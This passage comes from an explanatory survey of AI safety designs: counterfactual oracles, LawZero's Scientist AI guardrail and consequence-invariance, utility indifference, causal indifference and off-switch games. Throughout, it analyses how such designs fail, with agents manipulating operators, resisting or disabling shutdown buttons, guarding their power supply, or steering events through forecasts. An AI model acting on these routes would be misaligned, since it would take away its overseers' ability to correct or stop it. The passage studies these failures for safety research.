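Even this does not remove the forecasts that people read just before the silence began. Removing those requires periods that do not overlap, which for year-long questions means one round of questions a year. If society will accept silence in one year out of twenty, the oracle gets one scored round every twenty years. No choice of erasure probability avoids this trade-off, because every scored round requires a full period without a forecast.

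### Read mode, reward mode and the twin network

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, analyse the oracle with a diagram in which arrows stand for causal influence and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its reward. After removing any arrows that carry information the agent has no use for, they prove that an agent can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward. In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world, and from both of these to the reward. The system therefore has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it.

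A biased coin flip selects one of two versions of this diagram. In read mode, people read the answer but the reward is zero whatever happens, so the arrows into the reward disappear. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, so the arrow from the answer to the world disappears. The system therefore can't increase its reward in either mode by using its answer to influence the world.

This account explains the incentives clearly but doesn't determine which number the oracle reports. Everitt and colleagues use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the profit will be 0 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.3. The best answer is 0, the most likely value, under their reward, but 4.5, the average, under the squared-error rule. The diagram also doesn't show the second oracle. Neither oracle's answer influences the world in reward mode,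 so both have the safe incentives shown in the diagram, and both still forecast 10.4.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* models the oracle without a coin flip to decide whether an answer is hidden. In its twin network, the oracle's reward depends on how well its answer fits a hypothetical world where nobody reads it. No arrow leads from the actual state of the world to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

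If the coin shares no causes with F, the two designs call for the same answer. Let F₀ be the profit in the hypothetical copy. When the oracle answers, nobody knows how the quarter will turn out, so the expected value of F₀ is the expected profit under an intervention that hides the forecast. With such a coin, this equals E[F | E]. The noise coupling between the two copies doesn't affect the best answer, because the score uses only one copy. If erasures cluster in slumps, the coin's oracle answers 4.4 and the twin network's oracle answers 6.

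They also differ in what someone has to know to calculate the reward. Suppose the oracle forecasts 6, people read it, and the company earns 8.8 instead of the expected 7.8. Scoring this answer by the twin network requires working out what the company would have earned that quarter if nobody had read the forecast. If good luck added a fixed 1 to profits, the figure is 7. If it raised profits in proportion, the figure is about 6.8. If the luck would have been different without the forecast, the best estimate is 6. All three assumptions give an average of 6 over many quarters, so the choice between them changes the oracle's reward for this quarter but not its best answer.

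The coin avoids the choice by scoring only answers that nobody read. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* describes this as a concrete way to train the oracle in its diagram. Without a coin, the designer has to get the hypothetical copy from a model. The oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) works this way, and its erasures happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning.

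## Asking a predictor to suppose that its answer has no effect

A designer can show people every answer, rather than hiding some, and have the system suppose that nobody reads them. In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives. In Heitzig's numerical version, the startup succeeds with probability 0.40 if the oracle gives no answer, but announcing 0.40 discourages people enough to lower the probability to 0.31. An oracle that supposes its answer has no effect should output 0.40, but to work that out, it needs a model of a situation that never occurs.

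### A planning world that the designer edits

The oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* uses two worlds. The learning world is the real one, where at each step the system records the state of its surroundings, its action and the state that followed. From this record it learns a function L that predicts the next state. The planning world is a simulation that starts from the present state and uses L to project the future. The designer deliberately makes this projection inaccurate, whereas an ordinary planner needs it to be as accurate as possible.

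The oracle can only display text on a screen. The designer edits the planning world so that people there always see a blank screen. The oracle searches for the text that best describes that world two steps later, then displays it in the real world. The text affects the score in the planning world, but nobody there reads it, so the oracle gains nothing by choosing words that would influence its readers.

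In a structural causal model, this edit is an intervention that changes the equation for what people see from Screen := Answer to Screen := blank. It doesn't matter that the edit is false, because the design uses its causal models to specify a machine, not to describe the world. If the planning world is an explicit list of objects, the designer could go further and surround the computer with a barrier that nobody has built, or give the people weapons they don't have.

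The designer can choose what the oracle supposes, but what follows from that supposition depends on L, and L comes from a record in which the screen was never blank. Testing L against that record can't show how well it predicts people's reactions to a blank screen. For example, a careless program might store a blank as the number 0, which would make it equivalent to announcing that the startup has no chance. By Heitzig's formula, that announcement lowers the startup's probability of success to 0.05, so the oracle would answer 0.05 instead of 0.40.

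*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests two sources for the missing data. The designer can sometimes blank the real screen, which is random erasure again. Or the system can learn from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them nothing about this one. The second method doesn't require blanking the screen, but it assumes that an irrelevant answer has the same effect as a blank screen, which is wrong if a blank screen makes investors nervous.

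### Suppositions with zero probability

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that generates theories to explain its data and answers questions by averaging over those theories. It is meant to understand the world without having goals in it. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, a user can ask how likely an event is on the assumption that the system's output is deleted at once or has no influence on reality.

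The system treats this assumption as a condition, so it has to compute

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If the supposition X contradicts the training data, both probabilities on the right are zero, so their ratio is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the logical principle that anything follows from a contradiction. The danger is greater than a bad forecast, because a system with a hidden goal could choose an answer whose effects serve that goal, and training would not penalize it.

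Whether a supposition contradicts past data depends on its wording. "This answer will be deleted" concerns the future, so past data probably don't rule it out, but "No AI has ever influenced an investor" is impossible if the data describe an AI doing so. Suppositions that are possible but rarely true in the training data cause a milder form of the problem. If one training case in a million satisfies the supposition, then answering 0.9 where 0.4 is correct raises the average logarithmic loss by less than a millionth, so training does little to correct the error.

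Conditioning can only add to what the system has already learned, whereas Stalnaker's survey respondent gives up as many beliefs as the supposition requires. An intervention can also handle a supposition with probability zero, because it replaces an equation instead of dividing by a probability, provided that the other equations cover the new value. Supposing that no AI has ever influenced an investor would require a single-case counterfactual.

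Bengio and colleagues recommend checking that questions are consistent. They also suggest using a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy does not change the answer, but it must predict what happens when people read the answer, which is the question the supposition was meant to avoid.

### Forecasting the effect of an announcement

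A later version of the Scientist AI deals with that question directly. LawZero, the nonprofit that develops it, announced the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The design addresses the danger that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes may acquire goals nobody intended.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design whose central component is a predictor, Q. Training pushes Q towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed set of data. The design separates Q from a "scaffold", ordinary code that controls what is released. Q's model of the future includes each released prediction as a variable, written Q̃, and Q learns to answer questions in which an intervention sets that variable. For the founder, Q would need the following figures, calculated from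 Heitzig's formula.

| Announced probability of success | Probability of success after the announcement |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

Q can calculate all of these figures without supposing that its answer has no effect. It treats the announcement as an intervention, so the announcement changes only its estimates of the future. If Q treated the announcement as evidence, it might instead infer from a forecast of 0.90 that the startup had been strong all along.

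The scaffold looks for a prediction q that stays correct after its own release:

q = Q(success | do(Q̃ = q))

Here 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 all qualify. The scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If no value qualifies, the scaffold can release one that comes close to qualifying.

The guardrail, the part of the scaffold that blocks dangerous answers, does use a supposition that resembles "no effect". For each answer, it compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if the system withholds it. It blocks the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a set threshold or more. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is 0.70, while a rise from 50 to 51 per cent is only 0.04. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is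 the cautious choice, and say that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis.

This is a stepwise baseline, so small effects can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, its probability goes from 0.001 to about 0.96 without any single answer looking dangerous. The 2026 design therefore sets a second, overall limit, measured against a system that never answers. This comparison is the equivalent of an impact penalty's inaction baseline. The rule for single answers does not guarantee that the system stays within the overall limit, so designers have to check that separately or assume it.

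### Consequence-invariance

The main safety argument depends on training that never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what its answers would cause. Outcomes that people observe later may enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

Bengio and colleagues give a formal version of this requirement, which they call consequence-invariance. Consider every reversible way, σ, of reshuffling the possible worlds that leaves the past as it was and gives each event the same prior probability as before. Applying σ to a predictor means changing the statements in each query, so that (σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx). The definition then has three parts:

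- A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q for every such σ.
- A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q) for every predictor and every σ.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is always as probable as a step from Q to Q′.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and σ swaps heads and tails along with everything that follows from each. An objective that gives predictors a bonus when their announcements lead to worlds with heads would favour different predictors after the swap, so it fails the test.

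The ideal predictor, whose answers are exactly the probabilities implied by the prior and the data, passes this test. σ preserves every prior probability and does not alter the past, where the data lie, so every probability conditional on the data also stays the same. A real network will make lopsided errors, so the design requires only the objective and the training process to be invariant.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the protection with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. Any forecast that gives "right" a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 comes true. A predictor with a hidden preference for position 5 could forecast 0.75 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. But a mirror image of this world, with left and right swapped around 0, is equally probable under the prior. An invariant predictor that gives "right"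 the higher probability at position 3 must therefore give "left" the higher probability at −3, so it can't steer the marker to 5 from both places.

A predictor that meets the symmetry condition can still steer the marker towards 0, because the steering policy is its own mirror image. If the forecasts always give a probability of 0.75 to a step towards 0, the marker's average distance from 0 settles at 1. With even odds, the average distance after 10,000 steps is about 80. The training target excludes the steering policy, because the ideal predictor gives even odds in this example.

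The protection also depends on the prior, and it is weak where the world has few symmetries. A startup's success and failure are not symmetric, for example, so the condition does little to stop a predictor from preferring 0.10 to 0.90 or the reverse. An invariant predictor need not be accurate either, since one that gives the same answer to every question satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues add that invariance is difficult to test by observing a system's behaviour, and they leave the exact relation between the formal and informal requirements to future work.

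Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much extra harm even behind the guardrail. They group predictors by how far they are from the ideal one, as measured by the training loss. The bound is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the share after training is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that C exists, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly.

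Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small C, because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If each mistake had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. If one habit, such as underrating the harm done by flattery, could cause all the mistakes at once, dangerous predictors would be far more common.

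Safety in the 2026 design thus depends mainly on the predictor's training rather than on a counterfactual question. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training never selects for those effects. The guardrail still depends on a hypothetical case where the system withholds the answer. The theorem covers a single predictor and leaves open whether the result holds when several interact.

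### Heitzig's objection and the smallest consistent set

Heitzig's "wrong world" objection is to asking only questions that suppose the answer has no effect, a policy he finds in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) and elsewhere. The founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer, so a forecast of 0.40 describes a different world from the one she would live in.

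Requiring the oracle to announce a number that comes true once people have read it still leaves it three numbers to choose from. The founder's question gives it no basis for choosing, yet its choice affects her future. A system could learn to use that freedom to steer events. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice.

It isn't enough to require that the outcome of announcing a set C fall inside C. The sets {0.10} and {0.90} both meet this condition and have no members in common, so there is no smallest set that meets it. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, and is useless. Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down and act on part of it:

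C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the probability of success if people act as though the oracle had announced C′. If people adopt any part C′ of the answer C, the resulting probability is in C, and every value in C results from adopting some part of it. Enlarging C can only add possible reactions, so a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set satisfying the condition exists.

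We can build this set starting from the empty set, which stands for no answer and leads to 0.40. Readers who see 0.40 bring about 0.31. Those who then adopt 0.31 alone bring about 0.23, while those who keep both values in mind bring about 0.27, because in this example uncertainty moves the outcome back towards 0.40. Continuing this way fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and adds scattered points above it up to 0.40. The set never reaches 0.80 or 0.90, because each new announcement below 0.80 moves the outcome towards 0.10.

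Heitzig also defines a larger set, the smallest consistent set containing the starting value and every self-fulfilling number. For the founder, this set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90, which is neutral but tells her little. The designer must choose between the two rules in advance, which leaves the oracle nothing to choose.

Under simpler assumptions, the smallest interval answer runs from the no-answer value to the number that repeated questioning would reach. The main assumption is that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke. The founder's interval would then be 0.10 to 0.40. If the probability without an answer were 0.79, the interval would be 0.10 to 0.79, and if it were 0.81, the interval would be 0.81 to 0.90. A small error in the no-answer probability can therefore reverse the message. Heitzig's method replaces the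 no-influence forecast as the answer, but still needs a very similar forecast as a starting point. It also needs the reaction to every set that the oracle might announce, although people see only one. Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem.

### Questions that ask for a no-influence forecast

Every ordinary counterfactual supposes something false, so the predictor's false supposition is not in itself a defect. It is a defect if the user wants to know what will actually happen. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about risks want self-defeating predictions, because a good warning prevents the event.

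Suppose the flood-pump town asks how likely its pump is to fail in the next storm. The probability is 0.25 without servicing and 0.01 with it, and the town will service the pump if the forecast is at least 0.10. No forecast stays correct after its release. A forecast of 0.25 leads to servicing and a probability of 0.01, while a forecast of 0.01 leads to no servicing and a probability of 0.25. The forecast closest to correct is 0.10, which is wrong whether or not the town services the pump.

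If officials act on the highest number they see, Heitzig's smallest set is {0.01, 0.25}. The set is correct but doesn't show which number goes with which decision. The no-influence forecast of 0.25 gives them the reason to act. Better still, they could ask for two probabilities, one with servicing and one without. The forecast's effect then no longer matters, because it works only through the decision, which each question already specifies.

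### What the training data leave open

Even when a designer knows which supposition is right, training may not produce a predictor that uses it. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which its predictions never affected anything. Several rules fit such data equally well but give different answers once people read the forecasts. The table applies three of them to the founder's case.

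| What the oracle has learned to predict | Answer to the founder |
|---|---|
| A world in which nobody reads a forecast | 0.40 |
| A world in which people read a forecast of 0.40 from a simpler oracle | 0.31 |
| The real world, in which people read this answer | 0.10, 0.80 or 0.90 |

If nobody gave the startups in the training data a forecast, all three rules predict the startups' success equally well, so we can't tell from a lower training loss which rule the oracle has learned. Random erasures would provide some of the missing evidence, because they train the system during a period when people normally do read its answers.

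Rubi and Johannes also separate the world that an oracle predicts from its reasons for giving an answer. They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of a prediction when choosing what to predict. An oracle can predict a hypothetical world without being consequence-blind. A person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight answers about a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world where nobody reads its answer and still choose the description for its effect on real readers.

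One could instead try to build a system that does not know people will read its predictions. Rubi and Johannes expect this to be safer but much harder, because the system might infer that it has readers from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". If the system does know about its readers, and nobody can observe the hypothetical world, training may also lead it to describe a version of that world that is easy to predict but inaccurate.

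For the 2026 Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues suggest addressing part of this gap by training the predictor on questions that contain explicit interventions and on results from toy situations in which an announced prediction changes the outcome. Such examples would teach the predictor to distinguish announcing 0.40 from observing that the probability is 0.40, but they would not directly show how investors react to a forecast about a real startup. The predictor has to learn that reaction from other cases in which people read a forecast and acted on it, which relies on the design's assumption that the same causal mechanisms operate in the past and the future.

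## Off-switches and the supposition that the button was not pressed

The off-switch design of Soares and colleagues builds a false supposition into an agent that acts in the world. After a press, the agent's normal utility, U_N, gives way to the shutdown utility, U_S, plus the correction f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]. The second term of f cancels the expected value of U_S, so however probable a press is,

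E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

Until the agent sees whether someone has pressed the button, it therefore acts exactly like one that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will press, even if it knows that a press is very likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief". They prove that if an agent can't influence an event and gets the same reward whenever it happens, the agent behaves as if the event were impossible, so it will bet against the event at any odds.

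### Pressing the button when luck is bad

The formula conditions on the button not being pressed, and the agent can change what a press is evidence of. In an example from Soares and colleagues, someone will toss a fair coin, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can watch, or it can give up 1 unit of utility to build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If it builds the arm, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads.

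| Action | Value if "no press" is a condition | Value if "no press" is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 9 | 4 |

Under conditioning, the agent builds the arm. This gains it nothing real, since the coin still lands tails half the time and the agent then gets shut down. Under an intervention, the button stays up whatever the arm does, so the tails cases still count and building the arm wastes 1.

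The same reasoning applies to any lucky outcome, however improbable. An agent could buy a lottery ticket, arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses, and value the plan as if the ticket were sure to win. If it can't reach the button, it could commit to doing something destructive after each setback, so that people press the button. Conversely, if operators tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change the operators.

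Conditioning on no press distorts the agent's beliefs even when the agent builds nothing. Suppose the seal in the town's flood pump is worn with probability 0.1. If it is worn, operators notice and press the button nine times in ten, and they never press otherwise. A repair costs 1, and an unrepaired worn seal costs the town 20, whoever runs the pump. The repair is worth making because it saves an expected 0.1 × 20 = 2. But given no press, the probability of a worn seal is only 0.01 / 0.91, or about 0.011, so the agent expects the repair to save about 0.22 and skips it.

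Fixing the weights of the two cases in advance doesn't help, because the expected utility in each case is still conditional on whether the button is pressed. Arbital's article on utility indifference considers an agent that always gives a weight of 0.75 to the expected value of U_N without a press and 0.25 to that of U_S with one. An asteroid is approaching with probability 0.99. The agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid strikes, so the case without a press contains no asteroid strike.

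### What an intervention leaves unrepaired

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix these faults, but leave the details to later work. They expect another fault to cause more trouble. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and can gain one unit of U_N by leaving out the code that stops the machines when the button is pressed. Leaving it out would reduce U_S by 1,000 if someone pressed the button. The correction f would rise by 1,001, because U_N goes up by 1 and the subtracted term goes down by 1,000. The agent comes out 1 ahead whether or not the button is pressed, so it leaves the code out.

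Replacing both conditions in f with interventions doesn't change this sum. The cancellation is what makes the agent indifferent to a press, and it also makes the agent indifferent to everything that U_S measures. Jessica Taylor's version, causal indifference, therefore drops the correction and has the agent maximise

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

This agent prepares for both cases, but it cannot change how much each one counts. It would now write the code that stops the machines, because U_S is no longer cancelled.

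Designers must also choose the point from which to suppose that the button was not pressed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of indifference in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from the moment it reached the button, had the button not been pressed. If the agent expects 40 from that moment but 45 from a longer route that avoids the button, it takes the longer route. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether.

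### A rare event in place of the supposition

Someone has to supply a causal model to calculate E[U_N | do(no press)]. Armstrong avoided this in 2010 by making the agent indifferent to a random event, such as a quantum measurement that decides whether the explosives go off. Like an oracle's erasure event, such a measurement makes conditioning equivalent to intervening. Both results also remain possible. If the agent could work out that one was impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

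Taylor's construction uses a die with three sides, which someone rolls in secret:

- With a tiny probability ε, the die shows a, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes.
- With the same probability ε, it shows b, and the mechanism pulls the button down.
- Otherwise it shows a blank, and the button works normally.

The agent's utility is q × U_N if the die shows a, (1 − q) × U_S if it shows b, and zero if it is blank. The designer chooses the constant q, and a value near 1 makes the design close to utility indifference. The agent sees the button but not the die. When the button is down, only b matters to the agent, so it shuts down. When the button stays up, only a matters, so it carries on with its task. In practice the die is almost always blank, and the agent then scores zero whatever it does. It still behaves correctly because it can't tell that the die is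 blank.

The agent has no reason to push the button or guard it, because pushing it has no effect in the cases that count. Before the time of the press, it gathers resources and puts off decisions that depend on the button. But the design fails in two ways.

One failure is a willingness to make bad bets. Suppose people will push the button with probability 0.3, money affects only U_N, and ε is one in a million. A trader offers a contract that costs 0.1 and pays 1 if people push the button but it stays up.

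| | Worlds where the mechanism holds the button up | All worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that people push and the button stays up | 0.3 | 0.0000003 |
| Value of the contract | +0.2 | about −0.1 |

The agent counts only the worlds in the middle column, so it buys. It would pay up to 0.3 for a contract that is worth almost nothing, and a trader who sold it a thousand contracts at 0.29 each would collect 290 and almost certainly pay out nothing. The agent's beliefs about the die are accurate, but it loses money because its utility excludes nearly all the cases in which it loses.

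The other failure is more dangerous. People who push a button that doesn't work will try something else, such as cutting the power. Suppose U_N is 10 if the agent finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't, and that cutting the power stops the agent four times in five. In the worlds where the button stays up, the agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.6. If it can protect its power supply, or talk people out of touching it, and doing so lowers U_N by only 1, it expects 9. It will therefore block people's other ways of stopping it, even though the button fails only twice in a million cases.

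An agent that conditions on "no press" lacks the motive to guard against people cutting the power. If the button is reliable, no press means that nobody pushed it, so nobody goes on to cut the power. Conditioning selects worlds where people were content with the agent, whereas the die holds the button up and leaves them alarmed. Telling people not to cut the power would remove the motive that the die creates, but nobody could rely on frightened people to obey. A designer could instead intervene on people's decision to push. The supposition would then have to cover every other way they might try to stop the agent, and specify what they believe as they watch it misbehave without acting.

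Armstrong and O'Rourke generalize the method to what they call a causal counterfactual, which rewards the agent only in cases it can't influence. In their concert venue example, people check the ID of one guest in a hundred, chosen at random. The robot's reward for serving a drink is positive if the guest has been checked and has a valid ID, negative if the guest has been checked and has no valid ID, and zero if the guest hasn't been checked. The robot usually can't tell who has been checked, so it serves only the guests it believes to be adults, and it gains nothing by handing wristbands to teenagers.

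### Signs that a press is coming

An agent that treats the press as an intervention also ignores evidence about whether people will press. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. People press the button afterwards if the coin landed heads. The agent scores 3 for a paperclip followed by a press, 2 for a staple followed by no press, and 0 otherwise. It would do best to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which scores 2.5 on average.

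But if an intervention sets the button, the coin gives no information about whether it is pressed. Even after seeing tails, the agent gives a weight of one half to the button being pressed. It values a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

One can defend this behaviour because the coin matters only through the button, and the designer wanted the agent to ignore anything that works through the button. The behaviour is harder to defend when the sign is an engineer walking towards the switch. A well-designed agent would start putting its work in a safe state, but the agent with the intervention carries on as before because it treats the engineer's approach as unrelated to the button. These formulas do not provide what designers would like, which is an agent that responds to such signs but has no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed.

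Taylor and Chris Olah tried a different rule in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The agent uses the true probability that the button will be pressed under its own policy, but treats that probability as fixed when it compares actions. They illustrate the rule with four actions.

| Action | What happens to the button | Score if not pressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
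| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 |

The agent can't settle on any single action. If it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and given that press, it would have done better to shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would have done better to make paperclips. The only stable policy is to toss a fair coin between these two actions. The probability of a press is then 0.5, and the agent values both actions at 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button.

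So the rule protects the button. But the agent's true score is zero every time, because it shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when somebody does. It expects 5 because it treats the button press as independent of an action that determines it.

### Two subagents with opposite suppositions

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the agent into two subagents. The working subagent maximises E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations], where u₁ is the utility for the ordinary task. The shutdown subagent maximises E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations], where u₂ is the utility for shutting down. Both must agree on each action, or the agent takes a default action.

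When betting, each subagent acts as if the button were certain to end up in the state it prefers. They therefore agree that the working subagent will take full control if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown subagent will if somebody does. Before that, each can veto anything it rates below the default. If the working subagent proposes a machine that ignores the button, the shutdown subagent refuses. This addresses the fault that Soares and colleagues considered hardest to repair. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that neither subagent will try to manipulate the button, since neither believes that anything can influence it, though they are least sure of this claim.

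One objector described a lottery that would make the agent harder to shut down if it won. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. People press the button in the first and don't press it in the second, and both are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the agent wins control of the button, which is worth 6 to the working subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The subagents must decide in advance what to do with the button if the agent wins.

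| Plan after winning | Working subagent, conditioning | Shutdown subagent, conditioning | Working subagent, intervention | Shutdown subagent, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Under conditioning, both subagents want to leave the button unpressed, because doing so adds a good scenario to the working subagent's average and removes a bad one from the shutdown subagent's. Under an intervention, all three scenarios count whatever the plan is, so neither has this preference. The objection therefore fails against the proposal as written, and the objector accepted this. It would succeed against a version programmed with conditional probabilities.

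Another objection is that, under the intervention, the working subagent still believes that the button is independent of people pushing it, so it would buy the trader's contract. One suggested fix adds a third subagent that uses the unaltered model and cares only about winning bets inside the agent, but nobody has shown that this subagent would leave the button alone. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the proposal adds that interventions probably bring the usual failures of causal decision theory. For example, if someone predicts the agent's behaviour by simulating it, the intervention might have to set every simulated copy of the button too.

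Another commenter found a loophole when the agent runs for a long time. The subagents could agree to build a successor that pursues u₁ forever if nobody presses the button in the first minute, and u₂ forever if somebody does. Each subagent is certain that the successor will pursue its own utility function, so both accept. In reality, nobody is likely to press the button that early, and the successor then has an incentive to destroy it. Wentworth and Lorell's extended version has a separate subagent for each time at which the first press could come. A subagent that expects the first press in the tenth minute should veto this successor.

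The proposal also needs a baseline. If the default action is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent must be able to do better than nothing, or it will veto all work. And the agent has no reason to keep the button working or to protect the people who might press it. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the agent wouldn't particularly care if its actions happened to kill the operators.

### When indifference keeps people in control

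Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put several of these designs into one structural causal model. The agent acts, the human requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent decides whether to obey, and the system and any subagents shut down or keep running. They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if an intervention sets the request to "shut down", the system shuts down with probability 1.
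- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, continuing would be worse than shutting down.
- Caution: shutting down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral level, set at zero.

The caution condition stops an agent from making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least zero.

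Obedience requires an intervention because a shutdown request must work even if people never make it in practice. Tests can intervene directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, so the requests don't depend on what the agent has done, and lets the agent verify who sent them. Vigilance is harder to test because it depends on what people know and what is good for them.

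In this framework, utility indifference ensures only a weaker form of obedience, which covers requests people actually make. It also requires that the agent be able to obey after any first action, because the agent has no motive to preserve that ability. Causal indifference can ensure full obedience, and requires only that some obedient policy exists. Both rely on the assumption that an agent with no motive to influence the request will leave the human vigilant.

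That assumption can be false. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the operator earns the agent a small reward unrelated to the shutdown request, but also makes some operators fail to request shutdown when they should. Under both versions of indifference, the agent chooses to manipulate, and the human's expected utility falls to −0.25, compared with 0 for shutting down. A chatbot could do the same by flattering people to lengthen conversations. The supposition "no press" removes its motive to prevent shutdown requests, but the flattery would still prevent some as a side effect.

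The proposed algorithm makes the three conditions explicit constraints, so it works by definition. But two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility. A designer who could write that utility down would have little need for an off-switch, so practical versions of the algorithm have to approximate the utility.

### Waiting for a person's decision

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no supposition about the button. A robot can take an action whose value to a human, U, is uncertain, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot needs only to forecast what the human will do for each value of U.

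Suppose U, the action's value to the human, is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the human knows U and always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops every harmful action. The robot leaves the switch alone because it could infer from a press that U is −10.

This motive depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's judgement. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot bypasses the switch once e exceeds 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it bypasses the switch once e exceeds 0.05. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass a human who makes any mistakes at all, even when the robot is wrong and people need the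 switch to stop it.

The game is a special case of designs in which a system learns a human's values while trying to serve them. Carey and Everitt show that such a system can gain by manipulating the human. In their example, manipulation may shift the human's reported preference in a predictable way, which the system can decode. If the system is wrong about whether this human's report shifts, it does the wrong thing, and the human's expected utility is about −0.67. A system that obeys without manipulating the human gets about 0.67, whether or not manipulation would shift the report.

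Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied a narrower class, agents that learn by trial and error and can't rewrite themselves. One standard method, Q-learning, values a state by the best action available in the next state, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else, so it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A programmer can correct this by updating Sarsa as if the interruption had not happened, but the learning rule then includes a small counterfactual again.

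*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that escaped human control would then switch itself off, which would also warn people of what it can do. But the agent would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, a problem the paper treats as less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

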